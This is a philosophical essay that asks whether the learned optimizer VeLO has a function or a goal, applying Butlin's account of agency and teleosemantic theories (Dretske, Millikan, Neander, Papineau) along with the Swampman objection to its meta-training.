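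Arthur argues that stochastic gradient descent is a form of selection. Gradients are large when a network is performing badly, so poor weights change quickly and good ones persist. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) also describes gradient descent as a selective force acting on a network's random starting weights. One objection is that the gradient steers the changes, so they aren't random. Arthur replies that breeders also steer variation, and that counting such cases as selection does little harm.

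VeLO's meta-training had random perturbations, and poor versions of $\theta$ probably changed faster than good ones, even though the team rescaled each task's meta-gradient to length one. When most tasks favour the same change to $\theta$, their unit-length meta-gradients add up to a large step, while near a compromise between tasks they largely cancel. Still, Arthur's account explains how well-adapted features arise, but doesn't show that they have functions.

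VeLO may have a function even without a selected effect. A can opener's function is to open cans because people designed it for that, and VeLO's designers chose low final training loss as its score. Its design and the broader views of what counts as selection both suggest that its function is to lower the training loss by the end of a run.

### From functions to goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks what a system needs to have a goal, beyond having a function as a heart does, and begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets, finds them tasty and learns to eat them. An internal state that accompanies the sight of red pellets has come to cause pecking, partly because it accompanies red pellets. For Dretske, this history makes the pecking an action, while a thermostat's response to cold isn't one because the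 thermostat never learned it.

Butlin objects that this theory would also count AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as an agent. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" when its internal activity matched a pattern that pandas produce, so it meets Dretske's conditions. Its function is to classify images, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its training was supervised, so the feedback after each image gave the correct answer, and AlexNet's output didn't affect which image came next.

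In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward, which doesn't specify the best output. The system's output also affects its next input. A move in a game may earn no points but be the only way to reach a position where many are available. To perform well, the system has to learn to make such moves. Butlin calls behaviour instrumental when a system produces outputs because they contribute to good performance over an episode of interaction.

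On Butlin's account, something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

- A process that includes learning has led it to give different outputs to different inputs, at least some of the time.
- This process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and its function is to increase a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes in which the system and its environment affect each other.

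Only agents in this sense have goals. Learning can meet the second condition in several ways. Q-learning passes credit backwards. When a move leads to a position the system already rates highly, the system raises its rating of that move, and later its ratings of the moves that lead up to it. Other methods learn a model of the environment and use it to look several steps ahead.

A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best isn't generally an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A planner whose programmers supplied its model of the environment isn't one either, because it hasn't learned anything.

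Two systems can behave identically and still differ in whether they have goals. Suppose engineers use supervised learning to train a network to copy every move of a reinforcement-learning system. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its learning process was insensitive to instrumental value. A reinforcement-learning system frozen after training remains an agent, because its outputs still result from a learning process that was sensitive to instrumental value.

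### Whole-run scores and single updates

Butlin doesn't discuss learned optimizers or evolution strategies. The application to VeLO that follows goes beyond the paper, and Butlin might not accept it.

VeLO easily meets most of the definition. Its episode is an inner run, and its environment is the model in training. Each update changes the model's weights, and therefore the gradients and losses that VeLO receives next. VeLO responds selectively to these inputs because of meta-training, which functioned to promote a low loss at the end of each run. On Butlin's view, it doesn't matter that $\theta$ is now frozen.

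It is harder to tell whether information about how updates affect later inputs influenced meta-training. The outer loop received only the final scores of whole runs, not the gradients and updates along the way. Butlin describes reinforcement-learning systems as storing information about how their inputs relate to later feedback, then using it to modify themselves, but evolution strategies store no such information.

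However, Butlin also accepts Monte Carlo control, a method in which the sensitivity to instrumental value is less explicit than in Q-learning. Over many episodes, the system records the total reward that followed each choice in each situation, averages these totals, and shifts towards the choices with the best averages. It never has to represent which situation a choice leads to. The consequences of a choice affect learning only through the total reward that follows, and Butlin considers this sufficient.

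They affect evolution strategies in a similar way. Take an optimizer that makes two updates, each large or small, with these results:

| First update | Second update | Loss after the first update | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | 6 | 1 |
| Large | Large | 6 | 3 |
| Small | Small | 4 | 2 |
| Small | Large | 4 | 2.5 |

Suppose the reward is minus the final loss. Monte Carlo control would estimate an average final loss of 2 for runs with a large first update and 2.25 for runs with a small one. It would favour a large first update, even though this temporarily leaves the loss higher. After a large first update, it would favour a small second one, which leads to a final loss of 1 instead of 3.

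Evolution strategies would compare opposite pairs. Write $+1$ for a perturbation towards a large update and $-1$ for one towards a small update. Large–large ends 1 higher than small–small, and large–small ends 1.5 lower than small–large. Weighting the perturbations by these differences gives

$$1 \times (1,\, 1) \;-\; 1.5 \times (1,\, -1) \;=\; (-0.5,\; 2.5)$$

The outer loop steps in the opposite direction, towards a large first update and a small second one. So both methods favour the sequence with the lowest final loss, and neither uses the loss measured after the first update.

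Monte Carlo control assigns the score to particular choices in particular situations, while evolution strategies assign it to a change in $\theta$, which may alter thousands of updates at once. But when the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, Monte Carlo control gives every choice in an episode the same total, so it too has to average over many episodes to identify which choices helped. Butlin's reason for accepting Monte Carlo control therefore seems to apply to VeLO too.

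A problem for this conclusion is that natural selection also works on totals. A heart's beating changes blood pressure, which changes the nerve signals the heart receives next, and selection favoured hearts whose owners left more offspring over a lifetime. If an effect on the total is enough, hearts come close to meeting the second condition. Butlin can still exclude them by the first condition, since hearts didn't learn to beat.

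Whether VeLO has a goal then depends largely on whether meta-training is closer to learning or to evolution. Butlin distinguishes natural selection, which acts on populations, from learning, which acts on individual systems. Meta-training adjusted a single set of weights, so it fits Garson's account of selection awkwardly but Butlin's account of learning fairly well. On Butlin's account, it is therefore reasonable to say that VeLO has a goal, though the case is weaker than for a system trained by Q-learning.

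If VeLO pursues any objective, it would be a low loss at the end of the current training run, because meta-training selected for that in each episode. The objective wouldn't be to lower the loss at the next step, since an update could do that and still make the final loss worse. It also wouldn't be to lower the average loss across tasks, because no episode extends beyond one run.

Other meta-training methods would lead to different verdicts. Persistent evolution strategies use the loss in each segment of a run to evaluate all the perturbations before it, which is closer to Monte Carlo control's record of what followed each choice. The start of ELO's meta-training is more like Butlin's copied-moves example. A hand-designed teacher updates the model while the learned optimizer gets a score for proposing similar updates, so its proposals don't affect its next inputs. If meta-training stopped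 there, the optimizer would have no goal on Butlin's account, even if it reproduced Adam's updates perfectly.

### Several descriptions of the same success

In a successful meta-training run, VeLO emitted certain updates, which usually lowered the next loss, led to a low end-of-run loss and helped lower the meta-loss. Each step in this chain could help explain why meta-training kept VeLO's way of producing updates, so we need a reason to call one of them its function or goal.

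The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes the same problem in animals. In one example, a change in antelopes' haemoglobin spreads because it has a similar chain of effects:

| Antelopes with the new haemoglobin | VeLO in meta-training |
|---|---|
| Absorb more oxygen | Emits certain updates |
| Can move to higher ground | Lowers the next loss |
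| Eat better | Lowers the end-of-run loss |
| Leave more offspring | Lowers the meta-loss |

The best-known case is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Selection could have favoured its detector for finding flies, for finding food, or for finding small, dark, moving things. Which description we choose affects what counts as a mistake. If the frog snaps at a dark, moving speck that isn't food, that is a mistake if the detector was selected for finding food, but not if it was selected for finding small, dark, moving things.

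Dretske raised the problem using the example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets align with the earth's magnetic field and guide the bacteria down to mud with little oxygen, where they can survive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, they have malfunctioned or at least misled the bacteria, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly.

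Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* distinguishes two sources of this indeterminacy. Rival descriptions can refer to different points on a causal chain, such as a fly and the light it reflects, or to different properties of one thing, such as a fly's size and its nutritional value. VeLO's four descriptions refer to points on a chain, but its finished models also have many properties, including low training loss, low validation loss and perhaps small weights.

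The second kind is less of a problem for VeLO than for the frog, because the code that scored its runs used only the training loss. The history also helps somewhat with the chain. An update can raise the next loss but lower the end-of-run loss, and whenever the two conflicted in meta-training, the score favoured the end-of-run loss.

Philosophers have proposed several general solutions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* acknowledge, most of this literature concerns belief-like states, and a goal is more like a desire. None was meant for optimizers, so applying these solutions to VeLO again involves interpreting them somewhat loosely.

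**Dretske.** In 1986, Dretske proposed that an animal can determinately represent a distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways of detecting it. There is then no fixed list of nearby signals that it might be representing instead. The bacteria have only their magnets and can't learn, so what they represent remains indeterminate. A frozen VeLO can't permanently acquire new ways of recognizing progress either, so this answer wouldn't favour any of the four descriptions. If its meta-training had continued and kept finding new cues to a good final result, Dretske's answer would favour the end-of-run loss. (Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement.)

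Ruth Millikan decides what a signal means by looking at the part of the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system uses the detector's signals, and in the past it fed frogs when those signals coincided with food, so the signals mean that food is present. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, the bacteria's magnets likewise represent the way out of oxygen-rich water. VeLO's updates are used by the rest of the training program, which did its job in meta-training when the run ended with a low loss. Millikan's account would therefore favour lowering the end-of-run loss as VeLO's objective.

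Karen Neander argues that selection can't have favoured a system for a sensitivity it never had. A frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so its detector represents something small, dark and moving. VeLO responds to gradients, the loss trend and its progress through the run. It can't respond to the end-of-run loss, which lies in the future. On Neander's view, the best candidate for VeLO's objective would be lowering the loss as its current inputs reveal it, which is closest to lowering the next loss.

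**Papineau.** David Papineau holds that a desire is for the effect that selection favoured it for producing. A desire for food leads to eating, then to absorbing nutrients, and eventually to greater fitness. In 1998, Papineau proposed choosing the desire's immediate effect at the most detailed level of analysis where the desire still appears as a single component. This rules out nutrients and fitness, leaving eating. For VeLO, the result depends on what we treat as one component. If it is a single use of the network, the immediate effect is an update, which favours emitting certain updates as the objective. If it is the optimizer at work over a whole run, the effect is a trained model with a low loss.

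None of these answers favours the meta-loss as the objective. Every feature that meta-training kept for its effects helped to lower the meta-loss, just as every adaptation contributes to fitness, so we learn very little about what a particular feature is for from the fact that it lowered the meta-loss.

Millikan and Neander would disagree most about the optimizer that received gradients from clean images but was scored on corrupted ones. The philosopher Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, that illustrates the dispute. Kimu climb a hill every morning because they enjoy seeing red, and this happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. Selection favours the response to red only because it saves them from snorf. Pietroski thinks it absurd to say that kimu represent the absence of snorf, since they may never have seen a snorf and couldn't recognize one. Millikan accepts that they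 do, while Neander's theory implies that they represent red. Nothing the optimizer receives in a run carries information about corruption, but its target could still be low loss on corrupted images under Millikan's approach, though not under Neander's.

### The same weights without the history

If a random-number generator happened to produce VeLO's exact weights, the resulting optimizer would train every model just as VeLO does, because the history of the weights isn't an input to either optimizer. Yet on a purely historical view, VeLO has a function and perhaps a goal, while its duplicate has neither.

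The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard version of this objection in 1987. A chance collision of particles in a swamp produces Swampman, a perfect physical replica of Davidson. Swampman talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. Most historical theories therefore imply that his thoughts aren't about anything, which many people find very hard to believe.

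Such coincidences could easily happen with simple optimizers. Meta-training might select a step size of 0.26, and someone might pick the same number at random. The two rules would be the same, but only the first would have a history of selection.

Historical theorists have several replies to the Swampman case. One is that our intuitions about it mislead us, because anything in nature as intricate as an eye results from selection, so we automatically assign a function to whatever looks like an eye. Millikan and Neander compare functions and thoughts with water. People in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but this didn't show that such water was possible. They argue that imagining Swampman with thoughts may likewise fail to show that he could have them. Papineau replies that the theory concerns what thoughts are in the actual world, so an imaginary exception doesn't refute it. Butlin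 accepts that Swampman wouldn't immediately be an agent.

These replies are easier to accept for VeLO than for a person. Much of the resistance in Swampman's case comes from the thought that he would be conscious, and that if he had a sensation of red, it would seem to him that something was red. We don't have to believe anything like this about a file of weights. Garson also points out that many ordinary properties depend on history. For example, two people can be physically alike although only one is somebody's sister.

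The objection still limits what we can learn from history. To predict how VeLO will behave on an unfamiliar task, we need to know its weights and inputs, and anyone who knew these could ignore where the weights came from. A historical theorist can accept this, because history explains why the update rule exists and provides a standard for judging whether it has worked, but doesn't predict its next update.

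### Selection for fitness and the pursuit of fitness

Natural selection favours traits that help organisms reproduce, but hardly any animal aims at reproductive fitness. A hungry frog pursues food, and people who use contraception may pursue sex while trying not to have children. By analogy, meta-training could have selected VeLO for low loss at the end of a run and still produced an optimizer that pursues something else, such as an immediate fall in loss.

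The analogy doesn't undermine the weaker claim that VeLO has a function. The frog's detector can have the function of helping the frog feed even though it responds to small, dark, moving things. VeLO could likewise perform its function by following a proxy. On tasks where the proxy no longer tracked the final loss, VeLO would succeed at following the proxy but fail at its function.

The analogy is a more serious problem for the claim that VeLO's goal is a low end-of-run loss. One reply draws on Butlin's account, which separates the process that gives an animal's organs their functions from the process that gives the animal its goals. Evolution shaped the bird's eyes and its capacity to learn. The bird then learned to eat red pellets because they were tasty, not because eating them led to more offspring. On this view, we should expect animals to pursue food and other rewards rather than fitness.

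The two processes can give a trait conflicting functions. Garson's example is the brain's reward system, which evolved to pursue things like food and sex but can acquire, through learning, the function of pursuing cocaine. Garson considers it useful for a theory to allow such conflicts, though some philosophers object. He points out that the traditional theory allows them too, because selection can favour a trait in individuals while working against it in groups.

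The crucial question for VeLO is whether its final loss in meta-training was more like offspring or more like a reward. The loss resembled a reward because it came at the end of each episode and guided changes to a single system. It also resembled offspring, because VeLO never received it. If VeLO has no other learning process, the historical theorist can reasonably treat meta-training as the source of its goal.

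VeLO's LSTM, however, keeps a memory during each run. Meta-training could have produced a second learning process there, one that repeats the kinds of update recently rewarded by a falling loss. VeLO would then resemble the bird, with meta-training in place of evolution. On Butlin's account, its goal would come from this inner process and could be a falling loss trend, even though meta-training selected the process for lowering the end-of-run loss. Nobody has shown that VeLO learns this way, but its training history alone can't rule it out.
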